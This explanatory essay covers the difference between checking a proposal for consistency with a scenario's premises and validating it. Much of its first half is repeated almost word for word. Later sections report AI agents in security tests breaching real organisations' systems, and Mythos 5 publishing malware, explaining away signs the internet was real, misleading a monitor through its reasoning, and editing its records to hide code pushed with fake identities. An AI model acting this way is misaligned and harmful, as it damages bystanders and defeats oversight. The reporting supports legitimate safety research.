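# Whether a language model can check its own speculative solutions against the premises of a hypothetical scenario

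## What does it mean to check a proposal against a scenario's premises?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them for explanations, computer code and plans, including plans for hypothetical situations.

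A *scenario* is a hypothetical situation that someone describes to the model, such as a locked room in a text game or the computer network of an invented company. The model's solutions have to work in that situation. The scenario's *premises* are the statements that the model has to treat as true, even if they are false elsewhere. A *constraint* is a premise that limits what a solution may use or do. A *proposal* is a solution that the model puts forward without having tried it.

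Models often add an assurance that their proposal fits everything in the description. At best, that assurance rests on a *consistency check*, which compares the proposal with the premises to see whether they contradict each other. *Validation* is a test whose result depends on something other than the model's own judgement, such as trying the proposal in the game to see whether the door opens. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "checking".

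### Consistency, sufficiency and success

Some notation makes the difference exact. Let P be the stated premises, and B the background facts that people assume by default without writing them down (doors block passage, fingers can press buttons). Let s be the statement that someone carries out the proposal, and G the statement that the goal comes about. Then there are three things to ask:

- *Consistency:* can P, B and s all be true together?
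- *Sufficiency:* do P, B and s together entail G? In other words, is G true in every possible situation in which P, B and s are true?
- *Success:* when someone actually carries out the proposal, does G come about?

A proposal can be consistent with a scenario's premises without being sufficient to achieve the goal. This happens when the goal fails in at least one situation that fits the whole description. Usually the goal is achieved in other situations that fit equally well, so the description doesn't determine whether it will be.

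Checking whether a proposal is sufficient to reach the goal is meaningful only after the proposal has been found consistent with the scenario's premises. In classical logic, contradictory statements entail every statement, so a proposal that contradicts a premise would, together with the premises, entail both the goal and its opposite.

Whether a proposal succeeds depends on how the real game behaves, not on logic. A proposal that P and B guarantee will work can still fail if a premise is false of the real game, perhaps because the programmer made a mistake, and a proposal that contradicts a premise can succeed for the same reason. Most thought experiments have no game or other environment, so whether a proposal succeeds has no answer until someone builds one. A model could in principle judge consistency and sufficiency by reasoning over the text, though how reliably models do so is an empirical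 question.

Consistency is by far the easiest of the three to satisfy. John McCarthy illustrates this in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of his 1980 paper on a kind of default reasoning he named circumscription. In the puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests going half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. When the questioner objects that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out either. The questioner then excludes bridges, so the solver proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse.

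All of these ideas are consistent with the text. So are the same man's objections to the standard solution: the boat might leak, it might have no oars, or a sea monster might swallow it. Gaps in a description therefore allow absurd proposals and also let an objector reject sound ones. Adding premises does little to fix this. McCarthy suspects that the only wording without gaps would amount to stating, in English, the formal model of the puzzle that the solver was supposed to work out himself.

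A recent definition from research on language models runs into the same difficulty. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) tests whether models notice plot holes. Its basic definition counts a statement in a story as a continuity error if the story's other statements together imply its negation. Replacing that statement with a proposal, and the other statements with the premises, gives a definition of inconsistency with the premises, in which P entails not-s. But the paper points out that this catches only contradictions among things the text states outright, whereas readers also use common sense to find plot holes. Its wider definition therefore adds the beliefs of a reader, or of a community of readers, as far as those beliefs also hold in the story. In the notation above, P and B together entail not-s. The wider definition is better, but it is only as definite as B.

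### A door with a four-digit code

Take a text game in which the player has to get through a door. The description has four premises: the door has a four-digit code, three wrong codes lock the keypad, there is no network, and the system restarts every ten minutes.

Looking up the code online contradicts the premise about the network, which rules it out. Trying all 10,000 codes in a row contradicts the premise about the lock only if we also assume B. The fourth attempt is impossible because a locked keypad accepts no codes, which everyone assumes but no premise states. Trying three codes and stopping contradicts no premise, and it succeeds 0.03% of the time if all codes are equally likely.

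Now suppose the model proposes to try three codes, wait for the restart to clear the lock, try three more, and so on. This contradicts no premise either, but it assumes that a restart clears the lock, which no premise states. It is the sort of idea people hope for when they ask for an inventive solution, because it makes use of a detail that seemed incidental. If a restart does clear the lock, trying 10,000 codes three at a time takes 3,334 rounds with 3,333 ten-minute waits between them, so the search takes at most 33,330 minutes, or about 23 days.

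Other kinds of restart fit the same four premises equally well, and the player's prospects differ a good deal between them.

| What a restart does | What the player can achieve |
|---|---|
| Clears the lock and the count of wrong codes | Three codes per restart; the door opens within about 23 days |
| Clears the count, but not a lock that is already on | Two codes per restart, always stopping short of the third; the door opens within about 35 days |
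| Clears neither | Three codes in all, with a 0.03% chance |
| Clears both and picks a new random code | Three codes per restart against a fresh code each time; about a 63% chance within 23 days, and no date by which the door must open |

The waiting plan can correctly be called "consistent with the premises" whichever row describes the game, because consistency requires only that the plan could work in some game that fits the premises. The plan is certain to open the door only in the first row. In the second row it fails, although a similar plan with two codes per round would have worked. Someone who takes "consistent" to mean "this would get you through the door" has therefore misunderstood what was checked.

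The player can learn which row is right only from the game. They could enter three wrong codes, wait ten minutes and try a fourth. This would take far less than 23 days, though it wouldn't show whether the code has changed. If the lock is permanent, it would also use up the player's only three attempts, so it would be wiser to experiment on a copy or read the game's source code. In each case, an external verifier (a person or program separate from the model) gets the answer from the game, which makes the test validation.

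### Which background facts belong in B?

B would fill the gap if it included "a restart clears the lock". People know a lot about restarts, so this may go without saying, but there is no agreed rule for what goes into B.

Philosophers have argued about this most carefully for fiction, where the gap is the same. Conan Doyle never wrote that Sherlock Holmes lacks a third nostril, but nearly every reader would take this to be true in the stories. Most later writers start from the account in David Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978). Lewis considers possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) in which someone tells the story as known fact instead of making it up. Something is true in the story if it is true in the relevant worlds of this kind. Lewis gives rival rules for which worlds are relevant, and each rule amounts to a different choice of B.

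*Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* (Badura and Berto, 2018) compares the candidates. The most minimal, Analysis 0, counts every world in which someone tells the story as known fact. B then contains only logical and other necessary truths, which is far too little. It would not rule out Heathcliff being dressed as a circus clown at his last meeting with Catherine in *Wuthering Heights*, because the text of the scene never mentions his clothes. Similarly, entering the correct code in the keypad game would not guarantee that the door opens, because the description never states that it does.

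Analysis 1 considers only the worlds that differ least from the actual one. B then consists of the actual facts that don't conflict with the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) observes that this gives Holmes a liver but leaves open whether the liver is of average size. Whether the restart clears the count of wrong entries seems to be left open too. Some real devices keep the count in memory that empties when the power goes off, others store it permanently, and a world with one kind of keypad is not obviously closer to ours than a world with the other.

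Actual fact causes problems because there is so much of it, and the story's author did not know most of it. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, then on Analysis 1 that is true in the Holmes stories. This result is odd but harmless. Lewis discusses a more serious case. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by a bell-rope, and many readers identify the snake as a Russell's viper. But according to a passage that Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) reproduces, the Russell's viper is not a constrictor and could not have climbed the rope. If B consists of actual fact, Holmes got the case wrong. Lewis noted that the story never quite states that Holmes was right, so one could accept this result, but most readers won't.

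Analysis 2 avoids this problem by using shared beliefs instead of facts. The relevant worlds are those closest to the world as the story's original community believed it to be. A belief counts only if nearly everyone in that community holds it, nearly everyone thinks that nearly everyone holds it, and so on. Conan Doyle's public knew of nothing that would stop such a snake from climbing a rope, so Holmes was right under this analysis.

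The two rules would also give different verdicts about the keypad. Suppose the game's author had named a real brand of keypad for colour, and that brand has a factory master code that practically no one, including the author, knows about. A model that proposes the master code has found a solution under the rule of actual fact, but under the rule of shared belief it has added a premise that isn't in the scenario. I doubt that most people have a settled view about which verdict is correct, and the answer probably depends on the purpose. Someone designing a puzzle would want the rule of shared belief, while someone rehearsing a break-in test on real doors would want the rule of actual fact.

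## What does it mean to check a proposal against a scenario's premises?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them for explanations, computer code and plans, including plans for hypothetical situations.

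A *scenario* is a hypothetical situation that someone describes to the model and in which the model's ideas have to work, such as a locked room in a text game or the computer network of an invented company. The scenario's *premises* are the statements that the model has to treat as true, whether or not they hold elsewhere. A *constraint* is a premise that limits what a solution may use or do. A *proposal* is a solution that the model puts forward without having tried it.

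Models often add an assurance that their proposal respects everything in the description. At best, that assurance rests on a *consistency check*, which compares the proposal with the premises to see whether they contradict each other. *Validation* is a test whose result depends on something other than the model's own judgement, such as running the proposal in the game to see whether the door opens. Both are ordinarily called "checking", so they are easy to confuse.

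### Consistency, sufficiency and success

Some notation makes the difference exact. Let P be the stated premises, and B the background facts that people assume by default without writing them down (doors block passage, fingers can press buttons). Let s be the statement that someone carries out the proposal, and G the statement that the goal comes about. Then there are three things to ask:

- *Consistency:* can P, B and s all be true together?
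- *Sufficiency:* do P, B and s together entail G? In other words, is G true in every possible situation in which P, B and s are true?
- *Success:* when someone actually carries out the proposal, does G come about?

A proposal can be consistent with the premises without being sufficient to achieve the goal. In that case, at least one situation fits the whole description but the goal still fails. Usually the goal is achieved in other situations that also fit, and the description doesn't determine which situation holds.

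A sufficiency check is informative only after the proposal has passed the consistency check. In classical logic, contradictory statements entail every statement, so a proposal that contradicts a premise would, together with the premises, entail both the goal and its opposite.

Success depends on how the real game behaves, which logic alone cannot establish. A proposal that P and B guarantee can still fail if one of the premises is false of the real game, perhaps because the programmer made a mistake, and a proposal that contradicts a premise can succeed for the same reason. Where no game or other environment exists, as with most thought experiments, nobody can say whether a proposal succeeds until someone builds one. A model could in principle judge consistency and sufficiency by reasoning over the text, though how reliably models do so is an empirical matter.

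Consistency is by far the easiest of the three to satisfy. John McCarthy illustrates this in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of his 1980 paper on circumscription, a kind of default reasoning. In the old puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests going half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. When the questioner objects that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out either. The questioner then excludes bridges, so the solver proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse.

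All of these ideas are consistent with the text. When the same man hears the standard solution, he objects that the boat might leak, have no oars, or be swallowed by a sea monster, and these objections are consistent with the text too. People can therefore use gaps in a description to reject sound proposals as well as to defend absurd ones. Adding more premises does little to fix this. McCarthy suspects that the only wording without such gaps would amount to spelling out in English the formal model of the puzzle that a solver should reach by common sense.

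A recent definition from research on language models runs into the same difficulty. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) tests whether models notice plot holes, which requires defining one. On its basic definition, a statement in a story is a continuity error if the story's other statements together imply its negation. If we substitute a proposal for that statement and the premises for the others, we get a definition of inconsistency with the premises: P entails not-s. But Sclar and colleagues point out that this catches only contradictions among things the text states outright, whereas readers also use common sense to find plot holes. Their wider definition adds the beliefs of a reader, or of a community of readers, so far as those beliefs also hold in the story. In the notation above, P and B together entail not-s. This definition is plainly better, but it is only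 as definite as B.

### A door with a four-digit code

Suppose the player in a text game has to get through a door. The game's description has four premises: the door has a four-digit code, three wrong codes lock the keypad, there is no network, and the system restarts every ten minutes.

Looking up the code online contradicts the premise about the network, so it is ruled out. Trying all 10,000 codes in a row contradicts the premise about the lock, but only if we also use the assumption in B that a locked keypad accepts no codes, which makes the fourth attempt impossible. Everybody assumes this, although no premise states it. Trying three codes and stopping contradicts nothing, and succeeds 0.03% of the time if all codes are equally likely.

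Now suppose the model proposes trying three codes, waiting for the restart to clear the lock, trying three more, and so on. This doesn't contradict any premise either. It is also the sort of inventive solution people hope for, since it uses a detail that seemed irrelevant. But it assumes that a restart clears the lock, which is not one of the premises. If it does, trying 10,000 codes three at a time takes 3,334 rounds, with 3,333 waits between them. At ten minutes per wait, the search takes at most 33,330 minutes, or about 23 days.

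Other kinds of restart fit the same four premises equally well, and the player's prospects differ a good deal between them.

| What a restart does | What the player can achieve |
|---|---|
| Clears the lock and the count of wrong codes | Three codes per restart; the door opens within about 23 days |
| Clears the count, but not a lock that is already on | Two codes per restart, always stopping short of the third; the door opens within about 35 days |
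| Clears neither | Three codes in all, with a 0.03% chance |
| Clears both and picks a new random code | Three codes per restart against a fresh code each time; about a 63% chance within 23 days, and no date by which the door must open |

The waiting plan is consistent with the premises whichever row describes the game, because consistency requires only that the plan work in some possible game that fits them. The plan is certain to open the door only in the first row. If a restart clears the count but not the lock, the plan fails, although a similar plan with two codes per round would have worked. Calling a plan consistent therefore doesn't mean that it would get you through the door.

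Only the game can show which row is right. The player could enter three wrong codes, wait ten minutes and try a fourth. That would take far less than 23 days, but if the lock is permanent it would also use up the player's only three attempts, so it would be wiser to experiment on a copy of the game or read its source code. Each of these checks counts as validation because an external verifier, meaning a person or program separate from the model, gets the answer from the game.

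### Which background facts belong in B?

B would fill the gap if it included "a restart clears the lock". People know quite a lot about restarts, so that claim may go without saying, but there is no agreed rule for what goes into B.

The same gap arises in fiction, where philosophers have argued about it at length. Conan Doyle never wrote that Sherlock Holmes lacks a third nostril, but nearly every reader would take this to be true in the stories. Most later writers start from the account David Lewis (1978) gave in *Truth in fiction*. On this account, something is true in a story if it is true in the relevant possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) where someone tells the story as known fact instead of making it up. Lewis's rival rules differ over which of these worlds are relevant, and each amounts to a different choice of B.

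*Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* (Badura and Berto, 2018) compares the candidates. The most minimal, Analysis 0, counts every world in which someone tells the story as known fact. B then contains only logical and other necessary truths, which is far too little. Heathcliff could be dressed as a circus clown at his last meeting with Catherine in *Wuthering Heights*, since the text of the scene never mentions his clothes. In the keypad game, even the correct code would not be guaranteed to open the door, because no premise states that entering it does so.

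Analysis 1 includes only the worlds that differ least from the actual one, so B consists of the actual facts, minus any that conflict with the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives the example that Holmes has a liver, though the analysis leaves open whether it is of average size. Whether a restart clears the keypad's count of wrong entries seems to be open in the same way. Some real devices keep that count in memory that empties when the power goes off, others store it permanently, and a world with one kind of keypad is not obviously closer to ours than a world with the other.

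If B consists of actual fact, it includes a vast number of facts, most of them unknown to the story's author. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, then on Analysis 1 that is true in the Holmes stories. This is odd but harmless. Another case that Lewis discusses is a more serious problem. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by way of a bell-rope, and many readers identify the snake as a Russell's viper. But according to a passage that Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) reproduces, the Russell's viper is not a constrictor and could not have climbed the rope. If B consists of actual fact, then Holmes got the case wrong. Lewis noted that the story never quite states that Holmes was right, so one could accept this result, but it is a strange conclusion to draw about the story.

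Analysis 2 avoids this problem by replacing facts with shared beliefs. The relevant worlds are those closest to how the story's community of origin believed the world to be. A belief counts only if nearly everyone in that community holds it, nearly everyone thinks that nearly everyone holds it, and so on. Conan Doyle's readers trusted him about the snake, so Holmes was right under this analysis.

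The two rules would also give different verdicts on the keypad. Suppose the game's author had named a real brand of keypad for colour, and that brand has a factory master code that almost no one, including the author, knows about. Under the rule of actual fact, a model that proposes the master code has found a solution, but under the rule of shared belief, its proposal relies on something that isn't in the scenario. Neither verdict is obviously correct. A puzzle designer would probably want the rule of shared belief, while someone using the game to rehearse a security test on real doors would want the rule of actual fact.

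Relying on shared belief also has awkward results. It makes God exist in a Victorian novel that takes no position on religion, because Victorian England was overtly theistic. Badura and Berto cite a worse case, a novel written in Nazi Germany by an opponent of the regime. The rule makes the community's beliefs about Jews true in the novel, even though its author rejected them. With a prompt to a language model, it is also unclear whether the relevant community is the one person who typed the scenario, people who play such games, or the many people whose writing the model was trained on. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, adds a further complication by letting facts carry over between stories. A dragon can breathe fire in a tale that never mentions it, because other tales have taught the audience that dragons do. By that reasoning, if restarts clear locks in enough other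 games, they might do so in this one.

One could leave B empty on principle. In *Explicitism about Truth in Fiction*, D'Alessandro defends roughly this view, that nothing is true in a story except what its text states or what follows from that. He argues from sequels. Tolkien made it true that the ring Bilbo finds in *The Hobbit* is the One Ring by writing *The Lord of the Rings*. Conan Doyle could likewise have written a further story that gave Holmes a third nostril, and the result would have been silly but not contradictory. If "Holmes has no third nostril" had already been true in the stories, the new one would have contradicted them, so D'Alessandro concludes that it was never true.

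The argument is weaker against default assumptions that can be revised when new information arrives. On that view, Holmes lacks a third nostril until a sequel gives him one, and no contradiction arises. D'Alessandro also concedes that much the same reasoning causes trouble for his own position, and that one possible response is to accept that stories contain only trivial truths. Still, his account fits the keypad rather well. Just as a sequel can settle what the first book left open, the running game can settle anything its description left open, even if the result contradicts a reader's natural guess about restarts.

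McCarthy's circumscription formalizes defaults that can be overridden. He observes that, by convention, nothing exists in a puzzle beyond what the text mentions or what follows from the text and common sense. This rules out the bridge. If the sentence "there is a bridge a mile upstream" is added, the conclusion that there is no bridge no longer follows, so B has to change whenever P does. In the keypad case, the convention rules out a second door and a spare key. It doesn't obviously help with the restart, where common sense supplies two conflicting defaults: a lock stays on until something removes it, and a restart returns a machine to its starting state.

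McCarthy adds that the convention lets a puzzle solver infer that there is no bridge, but someone who met the six travellers on a real river bank would treat this only as a hypothesis. He also objected to simply calling the bridge improbable, because a made-up situation has no probability and people settle on the normal reading before they think of bridges. With the keypad, one could at least survey how existing games handle restarts. The survey would give reasonable odds for this game, but the player would still have to try the door to find out.

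Philosophers have not agreed on a rule for filling in a scenario's background. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kendall Walton, who framed his own versions of the fact rule and the belief rule, came to regard both as rules of thumb with no single principle behind them. Neither rule explains, for instance, why zombies in an ordinary zombie story stumble instead of running, which is a convention of the genre. Two careful people can therefore disagree about whether a proposal fits a scenario because they filled in different backgrounds, even if neither made a mistake in reasoning. A verdict of "consistent" is incomplete unless it includes the assumptions it depends on.

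This assumes that P is consistent, but long descriptions often aren't. Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Holmes story and his leg in another. To avoid the result that everything is true in such a fiction, Lewis divides it into consistent fragments and offers two ways to combine them. Under the method of intersection, only what is true in every fragment is true in the story, so neither location is true in the story. Under the method of union, which he came to prefer, anything true in at least one fragment is true in the story, so it is true that Watson has a shoulder wound and true that he has a leg wound, but not true that he has both.

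Suppose the keypad game's description rules out a network on its first page and has a guard reading his e-mail on its third. Intersection leaves open whether there is a network, so a proposal that needs one is merely unsupported. Union is more permissive and more dangerous, because a plan could use the network in its second step and depend on there being no network in its fifth, and each step would agree with something in the text. Lewis saw this risk in fiction, where union can lead a reader to believe that something impossible is possible. To catch the contradiction, a checker has to compare the steps with one another as well as with the premises.

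## What do models do when asked to attack a simulated environment?

The player in the keypad game could find out about restarts by trying a few codes and waiting, but a model that only produces text can't run that test. It can describe an attack on the world in its prompt, but whatever it writes about the result is also just a description. An *agent* is a model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a command line, so that it can act, read the results and act again. Transcripts from 2023 show a text-only model working on a simulated world. By the summer of 2026, agents were attacking practice systems in security tests, and some of their targets turned out to be real systems.

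### GPT-4 and the two constructors

*Situational awareness example* (Kanad Chakrabarti, 2023) contains rough transcripts from AI Safety Camp, a research programme. In the prompt, Trurl and Klapaucius, two robot inventors ("constructors") from Stanisław Lem's stories, have just realised that they live in a simulation. One asks the other what mischief they might get up to at its edges. An older OpenAI model continued the dialogue, and Chakrabarti gave GPT-4 a continuation he liked, along with further prompts.

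When asked for concrete experiments, GPT-4 listed seven. The constructors could reverse-engineer the laws of their world, confront it with paradoxes, overload it with computation, alter the flow of time, travel to other dimensions, contact whoever runs the simulation, or rewrite their own code.

The only firm premise is that the two characters live in a simulation, and hardly anything could contradict that. All seven ideas are therefore consistent with the scenario, for the same reason that McCarthy's helicopter was consistent with the river puzzle. Whether any of them would work depends on details the prompt omits. For example, overloading the simulation reveals something only if the inhabitants can notice the effects. If the program finishes computing each moment before it starts the next, a moment that takes a year to compute will feel no longer than any other. GPT-4 wrote that the overload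 could "potentially" reveal limits, but it didn't mention that the inhabitants would have to notice the effects. It also gave a perpetual motion machine as an example of a logical contradiction, but such a machine violates the laws of thermodynamics, which a simulated world need not follow.

In a footnote, Chakrabarti mentions GPT-4's "tendency to suggest ideas inconsistent with known physical laws" and thinks he probably needs better prompts. Inconsistency with our physical laws is different from inconsistency with the scenario's premises. Our laws belong to the scenario only if they are part of its background B, and nobody had decided whether Klapaucius's universe shares them. Chakrabarti reasonably wanted suggestions that were realistic for us, but he hadn't made that a constraint.

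He next asked how Klapaucius might carry out one of the proposals, given internet access and excellent coding skills. GPT-4 chose travel between dimensions. It planned to write software that simulates several dimensions, then send a virtual device from one to another. Chakrabarti marked the use of existing simulation software as one of the few realistic suggestions, but it is realistic only because the goal has changed from traveling between dimensions to simulating that travel. Klapaucius could use the device to learn about his own program, but not about the simulation he lives in. A consistency check would pass the plan because no premise rules it out, but a sufficiency check should reject it.

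Chakrabarti then asked whether anyone had built such a device, and why GPT-4 thought it would work. GPT-4 answered that no one had, as far as it knew, and called the device "a thought experiment and a fictional concept" that might work in a story. This is true, but to check its solution against the scenario, GPT-4 would have had to establish whether the device would help Klapaucius in his world. Chakrabarti had invited the confusion by asking about real devices first.

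GPT-4 also wrote two Python programs during the sessions, one of them in response to a question about how it would probe the edges of its own simulation. That program is structured like an experiment. It is meant to start from three physical constants, generate tests, run them, and revise its assumptions based on the responses. But the function that generates tests returns an empty list, so no tests run. The function that revises the assumptions returns an empty collection, so the program discards the speed of light and the other two constants in the first round, and after a hundred rounds it prints an empty pair of braces. Even if there were tests to run, the function that should collect the environment's response just sets it to "None", Python's word for the absence of a value. Programmers often leave placeholders like this in a sketch, and GPT-4 did describe the example as simplified.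 To make this an experiment, someone would have to supply both the tests and an environment that responds to them.

The other program draws a small map. GPT-4 wrote the program and predicted its printout without running it. The program makes five rows of eight characters, but GPT-4 predicted four rows of six characters and one of seven. Running the program would have exposed this mistake immediately. GPT-4 did put the letter V in the correct row and column, and it correctly explained that each object placed on a square overwrites the one before.

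These sessions are weak evidence about what GPT-4 could do, and weaker evidence about current models. Chakrabarti wrote that calling them "experiments" would convey "an unreasonable confidence in their rigour or reproducibility". He chose which continuations to pursue, nudged GPT-4 towards software-based ideas, and asked playful characters for mischief. He never asked GPT-4 to check an idea against the premises, which were almost too loose to violate. The sessions illustrate how an answer can drift from one question to another, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

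### Failing to check and failing to comply

Security tests give agents a type of premise that the constructors didn't have, a *scope*, which is the set of targets and actions that the instructions permit, as opposed to everything that is possible. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information called the flag.

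Suppose a tester asks an agent to open the keypad door in a practice copy of the game. The tester tells the agent that it may touch only that copy and that there is no network. But the tester has left a network connected by mistake, and the agent reads the door code from a stranger's server.

The agent may never have compared the server with its instructions, which would be a failure to check. It may have checked, found that the server was off limits and carried on, which would be a failure to comply. Or it may have checked but trusted the false premise that there was no network, and validly concluded that any server it could reach must belong to the game.

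An agent that trusts a false premise has to compare the premise with the evidence and give it up, which is the opposite of keeping a premise that contradicts what it knows. A more careful consistency check would not help. "There is no network" and "this server answers" together imply that the server belongs to the practice system, so reasoning more carefully from them would only make the agent more confident.

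All three agents behave the same way, but researchers can try to tell them apart by replaying the session with one detail changed. A reminder of the rule should stop an agent that overlooked it, and correcting a false premise should stop an agent that trusted it. Neither change should have much effect on an agent that knew both the rule and the facts and carried on anyway.

### What Claude models took the internet to be

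Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises from an outside firm, and their prompts stated that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The disclosure's explanation, quoted in Security Affairs' *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, was that when Claude reached real systems "it treated them as part of the exercise".

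On that account, the models simply trusted a false premise. But in September Anthropic (2026) published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and revised the explanation. It judged that some models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It also conceded that what Claude had written did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The four models described their surroundings quite differently, and different changes stopped them when researchers replayed parts of the sessions.

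| Model | What it took the targets to be | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | A note from the operator prohibiting access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | Not tested |
| Internal research model | Other competitors' targets in a sealed copy of the internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
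| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet |

Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's application and came across a real company with nearly the same name. In its reasoning, it described the website as real. When Anthropic paused the session at various points to ask about this, the model confirmed 89% of the time that it was dealing with a real company. It also claimed 75% of the time to have authorisation. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none.

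The replays are consistent with these answers. Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%), as expected if the model already took the company to be real. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, mostly cases of only reading, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The question of permission came up unprompted in the model's reasoning in only 1.5% of replays, one of the clearest failures to check in these incidents.

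However, the rule that Opus 4.7 overlooked wasn't in its prompt. None of the four prompts stated which systems were in scope. B includes the assumption that you may not break into a company's systems merely because you can reach them. Nearly everyone would include this assumption, though philosophers may disagree about Holmes's snake.

The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and eventually broke into a stranger's machine without checking whether it had permission. None of its reasoning described the environment as simulated, and 87% treated the machines as part of the exercise.

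The internal research model's target had shut down on a timer, and the model spent a long stretch of the session testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica. In its reasoning, it classed 31% of the evidence as a sign of a real system and 38% as a sign of a simulated one, and called most of the rest ambiguous. When Anthropic showed the same items one at a time to a separate instance of the model, that instance classed 66% as signs of a real system. The experiments returned accurate results, but they didn't settle the question, because the model relied on its own judgement to interpret them.

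This model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. That may have been luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. It always stopped when the researchers inserted into its reasoning the claim that the situation was real, and never when they inserted the claim that it was simulated. In another replay, where the instructions allowed it to end a broken exercise without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This suggests that at least part of the problem was that the exercise had no legitimate way to finish.

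### Mythos 5 and the evidence it explained away

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the worst of the four. The model published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. Its reasoning mostly described the internet as simulated. It described 72% of the outputs from the session as part of the simulation, clearly labelled only 1% as real, and did not address the question for the remaining 27%. Separate instances of Mythos 5 that saw each output by itself classed 79% as coming from real systems.

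That gap is less serious than it looks because the separate instances saw each output without the preceding context, so they didn't see the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. A reader who accepts that statement should judge more of the evidence to be fake than a reader who hasn't seen it.

The change in Mythos 5's answers during the session is harder to excuse. Anthropic stopped the session at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. About 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might shortly after it committed to its plan, but only about 15% did by a point well before it published anything. The premise about the internet can't alone explain the fall, because it stayed the same while the model kept seeing signs that the internet was real.

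The researchers also replayed the moment before the model settled on its plan, this time with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside its test environment about 45% of the time, much as before. It abandoned the original route in every replay only when an output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays. Mythos 5 was partly trusting a false premise, because refuting the premise did stop the original attack. But it also carried on when the premise was merely doubtful, when a careful tester would have stopped to check.

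Follow-up questions rarely made Mythos 5 act more cautiously. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. In the cases where it had admitted that harm was possible, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. GPT-4's retreat to fiction in 2023 was a much milder episode, but there too the model revised its account of the situation under questioning without learning anything new about it.

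It is difficult to say whether Mythos 5 "really" took the internet to be simulated. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the tools found an internal signal that the environment was real. These tools can invent explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

The model's written reasoning also misled a monitor, a separate model that reads an agent's work and flags dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic ran the session through the monitor, it flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results. The repeated claim that everything was simulated had evidently led to *false acceptance*, in which a verifier approves something it should reject. Hiding the reasoning does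 not always help, however. With the internal research model, the monitor flagged the problem only because the model had written about the harm it caused.

### When the instructions state a scope

The Claude incidents are a poor test of obedience because their prompts stated no scope. A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is a better test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks, with internet access deliberately left open. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

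According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. Errors in some prompts also led agents to conclude, incorrectly, that the exercise had no solution within its scope. AISI cautions that this doesn't fully explain why agents left the scope, because they also did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

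In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. These edits don't prove that the agent knew it was breaking a rule, because an agent that took the maintainer for a scripted opponent in an exercise would have had the same reason to hide what it had done. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, leaves it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

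Testing entirely in simulation avoids the risk to bystanders. On 28 September 2026, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with something the target relies on, such as a software component.

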